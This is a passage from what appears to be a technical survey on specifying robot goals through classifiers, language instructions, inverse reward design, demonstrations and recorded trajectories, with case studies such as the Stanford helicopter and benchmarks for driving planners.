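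*GRACE* (2025) uses language models for inverse reinforcement learning. Given expert demonstrations but no description of the task, the models write a reward program that explains the demonstrations. A person can read and check this program much more easily than a neural network.

### Showing the finished state

It is often easier to recognise a finished task than to write a formula for it. A designer can therefore collect pictures of success and failure, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use the classifier's output as the reward. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* give the example of putting a pencil case behind a notebook.

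A classifier is reliable only for states like those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning searches for states that score highly, so it may find unusual ones that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. The remedy is to keep training the classifier and add every state the robot visits to its examples of failure, even though some of those states are successes.

In simple cases, balanced batches keep this from teaching the classifier to reject success. Suppose there is only one successful state, and each batch is half examples of success and half states from the robot's own runs. If a quarter of the robot's states are successful, the best classifier gives success a score of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Even if all of them are, the score only falls to 0.5. But if the examples show ten equally common ways of succeeding and the robot always uses the same one, the score for that one falls to 0.1/(0.1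 + 1), or about 0.09. This pushes the robot to vary how it succeeds, just as GAIL rewards matching everything the expert does.

The slides report an experiment with 50 demonstrations on a real robot. Copying them directly succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 62 per cent of the time when it started from the same demonstrations and used their final states as examples of success.

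A designer can also skip the classifier and measure success by the distance between the camera image and a picture of the goal. Distance in raw pixels is a poor measure, though, because a change in lighting can count as much as a misplaced object. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a cup in the wrong place might change 400 pixels by half of the full brightness range, for a squared distance of 400 × 0.5² = 100. If a cloud dims the whole room by a tenth of that range, the squared distance is also 10,000 × 0.1² = 100.

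With either method, the picture of the goal doesn't show the route. A cup at the far end of the table looks the same whether or not it passed over a laptop on the way.

### Giving an instruction in words

Anyone can give an instruction, and it can include the route. To train a robot with an instruction, a designer has to turn the words into numbers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two ways to do this. In Language to Rewards, a language model translates the instruction into weights for a fixed list of reward terms, and a planner finds movements that score well. In RDA, a model that handles both images and text splits the instruction into smaller steps and rates pictures of the robot on each step. A third way is to use the instruction as an input to a learned reward or to the policy, as in the vision-language-action models described earlier.

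A judge that sees only images can miss important information. When the two researchers rated how fully robots had completed their tasks, their ratings correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Force and speed are hard to see on video, and the researchers expect automatic judges to have the same trouble. In their study, a model rated clips that didn't show the outcome, and a person had to catch the mistake.

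The words themselves are often incomplete too. "Stay away", for example, doesn't specify what from.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular surroundings in mind. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. It later meets lava, which she never considered. They treat her reward as evidence about what she wants, much as IRL treats a demonstration, and call the problem *inverse reward design*. They assume that

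P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training world)

where the return is what the robot would earn, by Alice's true reward, if it followed the written one there. A large β means that Alice is good at writing rewards.

Suppose the training world has a short cut over two squares of grass and a dirt path that takes two steps longer, and each step scores −1. Alice writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt path. If she doesn't mind grass, the short cut is better by 2. If each square of grass scores a further −3 for her, the dirt path is better by 4. With a β of 1 and a choice between two written rewards, one for each route, she would pick the reward for the dirt path 12 per cent of the time in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. A robot that started with even odds should now be 89 per cent sure that she minds grass.

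Suppose the true weight for lava is −10, 0 or +10, each with probability one third. No route in the training world crosses lava, so Alice's written reward is equally likely under all three weights, and each keeps its probability of one third. The robot therefore learns nothing about the true weight for lava, even if Alice wrote a weight of 0 for it.

Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. The three weights average 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward will still cross the lava if that is the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, which makes it go round the lava. The robot would also avoid something valuable, such as a pot of gold, if Alice had never mentioned it. They suggest that the robot should eventually ask her.

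In simulations, a robot that did not take its written reward literally entered lava less often than one that did, even when none of its 50 sensor readings was specific to lava. This robot had more difficulty when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

One of their approximations shows how close this is to learning from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in the training world under the written reward, treats that behavior as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs IRL on the result. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several training worlds. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the robot infers a single true reward from all of them. For example, the reward written for a world with lava is evidence about the true reward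 for lava.

### Adding demonstrations to an incomplete reward

Stuart Armstrong's *Goal completion* posts propose giving a machine part of the goal and letting it infer the rest from human behaviour. In his example, a rocket has to reach a space station and stop there. Each turn, the pilot can change the speed by up to 3 units. The stated reward is −1 per turn, which leaves out that a change of 2 makes the passengers uncomfortable and a change of 3 kills them.

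If we leave out changes of 3 for simplicity, the stated reward favours changes of 2, which cover the 36 squares to the station in 9 turns. Human pilots use only changes of 1 and take 12 turns. If they are flying as well as possible, changes of 2 must carry a penalty that is missing from the stated reward. The fast route uses eight changes of 2 to save three turns, so the penalty must be at least 3/8 of a point per change. The true penalty is 10 points, but the recordings are only enough to establish the minimum.

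A second *Goal completion* post describes what happens when the machine's list of features doesn't include discomfort. No weighting of the known features reproduces the human flights, so the machine has to propose a new feature. It could always invent one that fits the recordings exactly but would be useless elsewhere, so it needs a short list of plausible candidates. Armstrong suggests it could ask people before adopting one.

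The method can identify a penalty only if the demonstrator gives something up to avoid it. In the recordings for the first version of the example, the passenger never dies and a pair of dice never falls off the windshield. A machine can infer that death is bad, because the humans gave up a faster trip to avoid it. The dice fall off only if the rocket overshoots the station, which a good pilot has no reason to do, so the recordings do not show whether the humans care about the dice. The machine also cannot tell how much worse a change of 3 is than a change of 2, since the humans use neither. Armstrong suggests adding extreme examples, such as a flight with urgently needed medical supplies.

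One commenter objected that human pilots might spend ten turns on a paper checklist before moving. A machine that looks for a hidden reason behind every delay would then wait ten turns too. Armstrong replied that separating noise from performance was the next step, but the planner problem described earlier makes that step very hard.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The robot's reward doesn't include the vase, but Alice has been using the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she wants it unbroken.

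If Alice didn't care, suppose she would have had an even chance of breaking it each time she crossed the room. After five crossings, it would have survived with a probability of 1 in 32. A robot that started with even odds should then be 97 per cent sure that she takes care to avoid it. Their algorithm makes this kind of inference with the maximum-causal-entropy model, adding up the probabilities of every past that could have led to the present state:

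P(present state | reward) = Σ P(path | reward), over all paths that end in that state

It then adds the inferred reward to the written one, with a weight that the designer has to choose.

A simpler way to protect the vase is to penalise all changes, but some changes are welcome. In one test with a battery-powered toy train, the robot sees that the train is running and that a battery is gone, and infers that Alice wants the train to keep running. It fetches another battery even though the train isn't part of its written reward. Robots with a general penalty for side effects let the train stop.

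The inference fails if Alice never had a reason to go near the vase. The vase would then be intact whatever she wanted, so the robot can't learn her preference from finding it intact and breaks it, whereas the general penalties protect it. The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes apples if she has just arrived, but that she hardly cares about them if she has had all day to collect them.

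These were small grid worlds, and the robot knew their dynamics and features in advance. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

### Masked IRL: words for what matters, a demonstration for how

Demonstrations and instructions can each supply information the other lacks. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes a robot that brings coffee to someone on a video call and should keep away from the person and the laptop. Hwang and colleagues at MIT developed the method, Masked IRL. Its state consists of the 19 numbers mentioned in the first section. Most of them are irrelevant to any single wish, so a learner with few demonstrations can easily base the reward on the wrong ones.

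The method works like this:

1. A person moves the robot's arm through the task and gives an instruction, such as "stay away".
2. A language model compares the recorded path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the recording swings wide of the laptop, the model completes the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". If several completions fit, it returns them all.
3. A language model marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to the completed instruction. This list is the mask, m.
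4. A neural network learns a reward r(s | ℓ) that depends on the state s and the instruction ℓ.
5. The robot chooses the path with the highest total reward for the instruction it receives.

The network in step 4 minimises two losses together. The first is the usual maximum-entropy loss. The second adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises any effect on the reward if that number is irrelevant:

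masking loss = the average over recordings of Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where the sum runs over the states in a recording and the 19 numbers. Suppose the instruction is about the laptop, and a change in the person's position shifts the reward by 0.3. That adds 0.3 to the loss. A change in the laptop's position adds nothing, however much it shifts the reward.

With the masking loss, the recordings can outweigh a mistake in the mask. Deleting the numbers the mask marks as irrelevant would be simpler, but a wrong mask would then remove information the reward needs.

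#### The experiments

Hwang and colleagues built simulated people from five features: the cup's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each simulated person could want more of a feature, want less of it, or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 sets of preferences, excluding the one that is indifferent to every feature. They trained the reward on 40 of these sets and fine-tuned it on 30 others. The main measure was how often the learned reward scored the better of two new paths higher.

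Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better than a method that uses the instruction only as an input. That method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model.

In a second test, the instructions left out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The language model's completions included the correct missing object or relation 76.4 per cent of the time. The table shows how good the resulting masks were.

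| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by the model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Completing the instruction mainly stopped the model from marking too much as relevant. On preferences it had not trained on, Masked IRL with completed instructions picked the better path 21.4 per cent more often than the comparison method with incomplete ones. This figure is somewhat inflated because Hwang and colleagues ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a home user would not be able to identify.

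For the test on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The robot used the learned reward, without further training, to choose paths for new preferences. The gap between its choices and the best available path was 44.8 per cent smaller than the comparison method's, and 59.4 per cent smaller with perfect masks. The robot chose among paths that people had already recorded, which is easier than planning a new one, because a planner can find paths on which the learned reward is wrong.

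Masks alone also can't prevent the failure in Ngui and colleagues' test, where models tied the penalty to a place instead of the laptop. For "stay away from the laptop", the relevant numbers include the positions of both the hand and the laptop. A reward that penalises one fixed spot on the table depends only on the hand's position, so it incurs no masking loss. Recordings with the laptop in different places rule out such a reward, and Hwang and colleagues used 20 arrangements of the objects in simulation and 12 on the real robot.

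## Following a recorded trajectory as the goal

In the Masked IRL test, the robot used a learned reward to choose among recorded paths. A designer can instead make the recorded path itself the target, without a task reward. The robot may then repeat the stored positions, practise until it can stay close to them, or take a new recording as input each time it starts a job.

### Playback

Factories used the simplest version first, having a robot replay a recorded motion. In 1961 General Motors put the Unimate, the first industrial robot arm, to work in New Jersey lifting hot castings out of a machine. An operator led the arm through the job and stored its positions one by one, and the arm then repeated them.

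The controller compared the arm's joints with the stored values and corrected any difference, but it did not check where the casting was. If a part lay two centimetres to the left, the gripper missed by two centimetres. The factory therefore had to guarantee that every part arrived in the same place, facing the same way and at the expected moment, and that nobody stepped into the arm's path. In MDP terms, every run had to start in the same state, and the same actions had to have the same results.

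With those guarantees, one good demonstration would be enough, and learning would add little. For example, a robot that replays a recorded trajectory could deliver coffee reliably in a kitchen where nobody ever moved the laptop.

### Rewarding closeness to the path

A robot that walks or flies can't just repeat stored commands, because a gust of wind or a loose tile will push it off course. It needs a policy that brings it back. Reinforcement learning can train one if the reward measures how close the robot is to the recording. The usual form is

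r_t = Σ_i w_i exp(−k_i ‖x_t,i − x̂_t,i‖²)

where x̂_t,i is a recorded quantity at time t, such as the position of the left hand, and x_t,i is the robot's own value at that time. The weights w_i add up to 1, so a perfect match earns 1. The constants k_i set how strict each comparison is.

For a small distance d, exp(−kd²) is roughly 1 − kd², so close to the path the reward works like a penalty on squared error. Further away, it flattens out near zero. This prevents one badly misplaced foot from outweighing everything else, but it also gives a robot far from the path almost no information about which way to go.

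This reward compares the robot's position with the demonstrator's position *at the same moment* in the recording. Suppose the demonstrator moves at 1 metre per second, the reward has a single term for position, and k is 10 per square metre.

| What the agent does | Distance from the recorded position | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the path 0.1 seconds late | 0.1 m | 90% |
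| Keeps time, but 20 cm to one side | 0.2 m | 67% |
| Follows the path half a second late | 0.5 m | 8% |
| Follows the path a second late | 1 m | Below 0.01% |

This order is wrong for the coffee cup. The agent 20 centimetres to one side may be holding the cup over the keyboard, while the agent that is half a second late only makes somebody wait. A smaller k doesn't correct the order. With k at 1, the late agent scores 78 per cent and the agent beside the path scores 96 per cent.

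### Time alignment and checkpoints

One fix is to align the two motions in time before comparing them. Dynamic time warping, which researchers developed to recognise words spoken at different speeds, pairs each moment of the robot's run with a moment of the recording. The pairs must stay in order, but one moment of either motion can be paired with several moments of the other. The algorithm chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance, so a robot that waits for half a second and then follows the path perfectly has a distance of zero.

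If the times can stretch without limit, an agent that waits for an hour can still match the recording, so the designer has to limit the stretching. Timing can also be part of the task. A juggler will drop the balls if their hands follow the right path half a second late.

Checkpoints are a looser repair. The agent has to pass certain stages in order, and its speed and exact route between them don't matter. Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019), in *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, find the stages automatically:

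1. Cut every expert trajectory into the same number of equal stretches, and number them in order.
2. Train a neural network to predict the number from the state.
3. Use dynamic time warping to put the predictions for each trajectory back in order, and train the network again on the corrected numbers.
4. Repeat until few of the numbers change.

The stage number then serves as the potential in potential shaping, so the agent gains reward by moving to the next stage and loses it by going back. States unlike any in the recordings could get misleading numbers, so a second network detects them and sets their number to zero.

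The method clearly beat the alternatives in two simulated mazes, one for a rolling ball and one for a four-legged robot. On open ground, agents trained with a reward based on estimated values learned faster at first, but the two methods performed equally well by the end.

The shaping doesn't change the goal, which is still a reward of 1 at the end, so an agent that finds a shortcut that skips the checkpoints is free to take it. If the checkpoints are supposed to keep a cup away from a laptop, the designer has to require the agent to pass through them.

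### The Stanford helicopter

Aerobatics suits trajectory goals unusually well, because the purpose of a manoeuvre is to fly a particular path. A group at Stanford worked on aerobatic flight for several years with model helicopters about 1.4 metres long. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported four manoeuvres: a flip, a roll and two "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with the nose or the tail pointing at the centre.

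For the flips and rolls in *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, the team wrote the target trajectory by hand. In this trajectory, the helicopter turned over while staying at a fixed point in the air, which no real helicopter can do. The controller therefore always deviated from the target in some way and had to trade off some errors against others.

A trajectory recorded from a real flight avoids this problem, since a helicopter has already flown it. But even an expert pilot drifts during a flip, and a helicopter that tracked the recording would drift the same way.

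#### Combining several flights

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, reasoned that a pilot makes different mistakes on each flight, so several flights together may reveal the trajectory he intended.

Averaging the recorded helicopter flights doesn't work. If one recording has a flip every second and another has one every 1.2 seconds, then after three seconds the first helicopter is upright and the second is upside down. Even with the timing corrected, the average of two recorded flights may be impossible to fly.

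They treated the intended flight as a hidden sequence of states and controls, z, and each recording, y, as a distorted view of it:

z at the next step = f(z) + correction + noise

y at moment j = z at the matching moment + drift + noise

Here f is a rough model of how the helicopter moves. The first equation keeps the intended flight close to something the helicopter can do. The matching moment in the second equation allows for differences in speed. The hidden sequence has twice as many steps as an average recording, and each recorded step moves one, two or three steps forward in it. The drift changes slowly and is separate for each recording, so the method can remove it.

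The method uses the pilot's advice as an extra measurement. For a flip, the advice is that the helicopter should stay in place, which the method treats as a noisy measurement of the intended position. The noise is included because a perfectly stationary flip is impossible.

The algorithm alternates between two problems that are easier to solve separately. It holds the timing fixed while estimating the intended flight and the amount of each kind of noise. Then it holds the intended flight fixed and uses dynamic time warping to realign each recording with that flight.

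Aligning the recordings also improved the model of the helicopter. The rough model left out the air that the rotor stirs up, and during violent manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. Because these errors recurred at the same points in each flight, the team could use the aligned recordings to fit a separate correction for each part of the manoeuvre.

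In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), the pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team used the best five or so flights. Teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. In flight, the controller planned two seconds ahead and revised its plan 20 times a second.

#### What it flew

In the rolls, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the hand-written target. The difference was greater in the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The team's repeated attempts to write a target for it by hand had all failed, but with the combined recordings, the helicopter flew it on the first try.

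The helicopter also flew two complete airshows, each with more than ten manoeuvres in rapid succession. In the first airshow, its typical distance from the target fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75 metres after the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

A recording can also be altered, or used as the target for only part of a task. The helicopter landed with its engine off 25 times without damage, and only one phase of the landing needed a recorded trajectory. During the initial glide, the target was a steady speed and rotor rate. For the flare, which slows the helicopter near the ground, the team took the pilot's best trajectory and slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed. For the last half-metre, the target was to stay level and still.

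The other was "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The team removed the direction of the nose from the target, so only the tilt of the rotor mattered, and then set a spin rate of 320 degrees per second.

A related project, *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (2010), learned adjustable versions of manoeuvres from several demonstrations. Abbeel, Coates and Ng also suggested building a library of short recorded manoeuvres that a planner could join together, so that a pilot wouldn't have to demonstrate every mission.

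#### What happened to inverse reinforcement learning

Dvijotham and Todorov write that the group "eventually gave up" on its apprenticeship learning method "and simply recorded reference trajectories", but the group's own papers support only part of this.

The controller's reward was a penalty on squared errors:

−(s_t − s*_t)ᵀ Q (s_t − s*_t), with similar penalties on the controls

The designer has to specify both the target s*_t and the weights in Q, which determine, for example, how much position error is acceptable to avoid a given amount of tilt. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues tried to find the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. They recorded a pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's 2004 feature-matching algorithm, but found that the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly.

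They therefore did by hand what the algorithm does automatically. In each round they flew the helicopter, looked for the feature that differed most from the pilot's flight and changed its weight, and a few rounds were enough. For instance, their first flip controller oscillated while the pilot's flips didn't, so they raised the penalty on rapid changes in the controls.

The team gave up on running the algorithm as written but kept the idea. Dvijotham and Todorov use the story to illustrate how much work it takes to solve the planning problem repeatedly, but the team gives safety as its reason. Dvijotham and Todorov also cite the wrong paper for recorded trajectories, since the flips and rolls in that paper followed hand-written targets. The recordings came in 2008, and combining them was not simple.

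The recordings reduced the need for inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of weights worked with the combined trajectories. They think this is because the helicopter could fly the target almost exactly. When it can match every part of the target at once, it hardly matters which errors the weights penalize more.

Whether learning a target trajectory counts as inverse reinforcement learning is partly a matter of terminology. Coates and colleagues distinguish the two because inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward, while their method extracts a trajectory. Stuart Russell and Lawrence Saul (2009), in *Technical Perspective*, describe the same work as learning a reward that specifies which trajectories are desirable and how to penalise deviations.

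Both descriptions fit the formula, but this reward is not compact in the way Ng and Russell had in mind. The penalties need about 21 weights, while a one-minute path of target states takes 14,400 numbers (12 for each of the controller's 20 steps per second), so almost all of the information about what to do is in the path.

### Motion capture and humanoid robots

Animators can easily recognise a good cartwheel but find it hard to write a formula for one, the same problem aerobatic pilots have with their manoeuvres. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to reproduce recordings of human movement, including backflips and spinning kicks. Its reward had the exponential form above, with 65 per cent of the weight on joint angles and the rest on joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. In the centre-of-mass term, k was 10, as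 in the earlier example.

That reward is almost flat far from the path, so an untrained character that falls at the start of a backflip would never receive the reward for landing. Peng and colleagues therefore started training runs at random points in the recording, including in mid-air, and ended a run as soon as the character fell.

A second reward can specify a task, such as throwing a ball at a target, while the recording specifies the style of movement. The robotics company Figure uses this combination in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its robot earns reward for resembling recorded human walking, with heel strikes and swinging arms, and additional reward for keeping to the commanded speed, saving power and staying upright when pushed.

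#### One policy for thousands of motions

DeepMimic usually needed a separate policy for each recording. A general motion tracker instead receives the recording as an input and has to follow any motion, including ones it has never practised. *LIMMT* (2026) measures success in the standard way, as the share of motions that the robot tracks to the end. The standard training set in that paper has about 14,000 clips from AMASS, a motion-capture collection.

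Success rates are now high. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) tests SONIC, a 2025 tracker trained on about 700 hours of motion. In simulation, SONIC succeeded on 98.4 per cent of 8,802 held-out motions, even with noise added to its observations. It did better on every measure than versions trained on about 40 hours of motion with a twentieth of the computing time.

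*Myodyssey* (2026) controls a simulated human body through its muscles, which is harder than driving motors at the joints. Its single policy tracked 97.8 per cent of the test clips with a tolerance of half a metre. It also tracked all 108 test motions from a collection it had not trained on.

A robot can have a high success rate and still be in the wrong place. In tests that let SONIC run to the end of every motion, its horizontal position was off by an average of 22 per cent of the robot's height, or about 29 centimetres for a robot 1.3 metres tall. The error for its body parts was under 3 per cent, presumably because that error is measured relative to the trunk. So the robot held the right poses but drifted across the floor. This drift would hardly matter in a dance, but a robot carrying a cup of coffee could put it down in the wrong place.

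The trackers also work outside simulation. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) transferred their tracker to a real Unitree G1, a widely used research humanoid, without further training. The robot followed a variety of movements and kept its balance when pushed.

#### Fitting the motion to the body

A robot can't use a person's recorded motion as its exact target, because its limbs differ from the person's in length and weight. Someone first has to convert the recording, and a careless conversion can produce a target that no machine could follow, as happened early on to the helicopter team. *OmniTrack* (2026) addresses this by tracking references that are consistent with the robot's physics.

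*MimicAll* (2026) uses one policy for many different humanoids. In one test, the policy performed one motion on three versions of the G1 that weighed between 20.6 and 40.1 kilograms. Each body got its own converted version of the reference motion. The conversion determines what counts as "the same motion" on a different body, for example whether a robot with short arms should copy the angle of the elbow or the position of the hand. The angle is probably more important for a wave, but to pick up a cup the robot has to copy the hand position.

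### Demonstrations as prompts

A motion tracker copies the movements in its input recording more or less exactly. In *one-shot imitation*, the policy also receives a demonstration as input, but it has to do the same task in a scene where the same movements would fail.

Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the idea in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017). They trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task, giving it the whole of one and training it to predict the actions in the other. The tasks involved stacking blocks in simulation. The blocks started in different places in the two demonstrations, so copying the hand's path would not work, and the network had to infer which block belonged on which. They trained it on 140 arrangements of towers and tested it on 43 new ones. The network could build new arrangements, though it failed more often when they took more steps.

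Imitating a demonstration with new objects is a separate challenge. In *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017), Finn, Yu and colleagues showed a real robot one demonstration of placing an item in a container, then had it do the task with objects that were not in its training data. It chose the correct container in 90 per cent of attempts, but in only 68 per cent when it received the video without the recorded arm movements.

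A demonstration used as a goal can come from outside the robot's own environment. Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017), in *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, trained a network to score how well a tune on a simulated piano matched a page of sheet music. For tunes outside its training data, the network picked the right page 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. With guitar recordings instead of pages, it was right 90 per cent of the time. But training required matched examples, and each new medium required a new network.

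These early systems depended on many demonstrations of related tasks. *Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2025) avoids this by training on arbitrary movements around simulated objects. The network learns from them how to carry a motion over from one scene to another, even though the movements don't accomplish anything useful. The robot can then learn a real task from one or two demonstrations.

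*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski and colleagues, 2025) returns to a method close to playback. The robot stores one demonstration for each task. For a new job, it retrieves the most relevant recording, moves its hand to the same position relative to the object as in the recording, and repeats the stored movement. One person taught it 1,000 everyday tasks in less than 24 hours, and it could also handle new objects of a familiar kind. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, treating the positioning of the hand and the movement that follows as separate stages needed about a tenth as much data as behavioural cloning with a single policy.

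The old factory robot needed the part to be in the same place on the table. This one needs only its hand to be in the same place relative to the part, which is much easier to arrange in a home. But a person or program has to choose which object the movement is relative to. The choice is obvious when the robot is picking up a cup. It is harder when the robot carries the cup past a laptop to the end of the table, because the start of the path depends on the counter, the middle on the laptop and the end on the table. If the laptop moves, shifting the whole path with it would put the cup down in the wrong place.

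## Why trajectories have rarely served as goals

Recorded paths have worked well as goals for helicopters and humanoid robots, where the movement itself is the task. Outside motion control, few systems treat a trajectory as the definition of success. A block-stacking robot, for example, may learn from a trajectory or receive one as a prompt, but it succeeds only if the right blocks end up on top of each other. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) lists ten uses of demonstrations, only one of which is serving as a reference. Others include training a policy, inferring a reward and learning a model of the world.

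Self-driving cars were still a partial exception in 2026. Many planners learn to predict the path a human driver took, and researchers often score them by how far the predicted path is from the driver's. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) scores one planner this way and two others on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Overall, trajectories still seem to have rarely served as goals, though this is a judgement based on published systems and not a count of them.

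### Someone has to choose a distance

A recording by itself only separates exact copies from everything else. To rank the near misses, a designer has to choose a distance, and that choice acts as a hidden reward. The usual choice in driving is the average displacement error:

ADE = the average of ‖p̂_h − p_h‖ over the planned positions

Here p_h is the position of the human's car at moment h, and p̂_h is the position in the plan.

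Suppose a recording shows a driver passing a cyclist at 10 metres per second with 1.5 metres to spare. One plan passes a metre closer, and another passes a metre further away. Both have an error of 1 metre, though the closer one nearly hits the cyclist. A plan that follows the recorded path but runs late can have an even larger error, as in the coffee-cup example.

The choice of distance measure matters less if the agent can match the recording almost exactly, as the Stanford helicopter could. In traffic an exact match is rarely possible, so the measure determines which errors the car makes. A designer could learn the measure from data, but that would be inferring a reward again.

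### Closeness to the human path and driving quality

Driving is a good test of this objection because planners and people control the same kind of vehicle, and benchmarks can measure both how closely a planner matches a human and how well it drives. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. One nuPlan score measures how close a plan stays to the human's path over eight seconds. The others measure things like collisions, progress and comfort while the planner drives, with the other cars either repeating their recorded movements or reacting to the planner. All scores run from 0 to 100.

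| Planner | Closeness to human path | Driving, other cars replayed | Driving, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The first three planners learned from recordings. PDM-Open came closest to the human path using only its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, without any information about other cars. IDM is a simple rule, more than twenty years old, for following a lane and keeping a safe distance. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variations of that rule and picks the best.

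PDM-Hybrid is PDM-Closed plus a network that adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller never uses that part, so the two planners drive identically, yet the adjustment doubles the closeness score from 42 to 84.

The comparison favours PDM-Closed, because it picks its paths with a score much like the benchmark's own. But later work supports the same conclusion. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between displacement error and driving scores in nuPlan. The problem seems to be measuring distance rather than testing on recordings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners on a score that uses recorded scenes but measures things such as collisions and progress. The score's rank correlation with driving in a separate simulator was 0.90.

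The evidence from human ratings is more mixed. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters at the self-driving company Waymo scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 in each of many rare situations, such as an animal on the road. A new plan gets the rating of a path it stays close to. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance three seconds ahead is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. Beyond that the score drops quickly, so a plan 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 gets 6.3 at that moment. The score still depends on distance from a path, but it allows more than one good answer and explicitly penalises sideways errors more than bad timing. Across 19 systems, the score was only mildly related to displacement error.

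Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked people more directly whether a plan's departure from the human path added a danger in 151 difficult scenes. The planner with the smallest average error (2.44 metres) added a danger in 65 per cent of scenes, compared with 51 per cent for the planner with the largest (2.62 metres). However, the difference in error was small, and there were only three planners. Among the plans of any single planner, those with larger errors tended to be more dangerous, and displacement error tracked the dangers better than Waymo's rater score did. Of the plans with the highest rater scores, 40 per cent still added a danger.

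Distance from the human path is therefore some evidence of bad driving, but it can't reliably show which of two planners is safer. Sun and colleagues also found that annotators needed to see the human path to give consistent answers. This is probably because a recorded path is a useful standard for someone who already knows what is dangerous on a road.

### Chance can make the path impossible to repeat

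If each step has a 95 per cent chance of going as it did in the recording, a 50-step path has only an 8 per cent chance of happening again. The right path may also change with the situation. For example, a recording of someone driving through a green light doesn't show what to do at a red one.

In the table's replay row, the human's own path scored 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements but 80 when they reacted, presumably because those cars were no longer where the human had met them.

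An agent can handle some disturbances by steering back to the path, as a helicopter does after a gust of wind. That works as long as the path is still a good one after the disturbance. To allow for chance more generally, a designer can train the agent to match how often the expert visits each state, as GAIL does. The goal is then a set of visit frequencies over many runs instead of a trajectory.

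### The recording covers only some situations

A recording of someone carrying a cup from the counter doesn't show a path from the sink. A planner can also drift into situations that weren't recorded, as cloned policies do. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that learned planners predicted human decisions well on nuPlan's recordings but struggled in simulation because of this drift. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the drift as one of the structural reasons why scores on recordings and in simulation don't match.

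A path and a way to measure distance from it technically define a goal from every starting point, which is to return to the path. This may be a bad goal, since the shortest way back from the sink could pass over the laptop. Robots that take demonstrations as prompts do better, but most of the information they need comes from the other scenes they trained on.

### No credit for improvement

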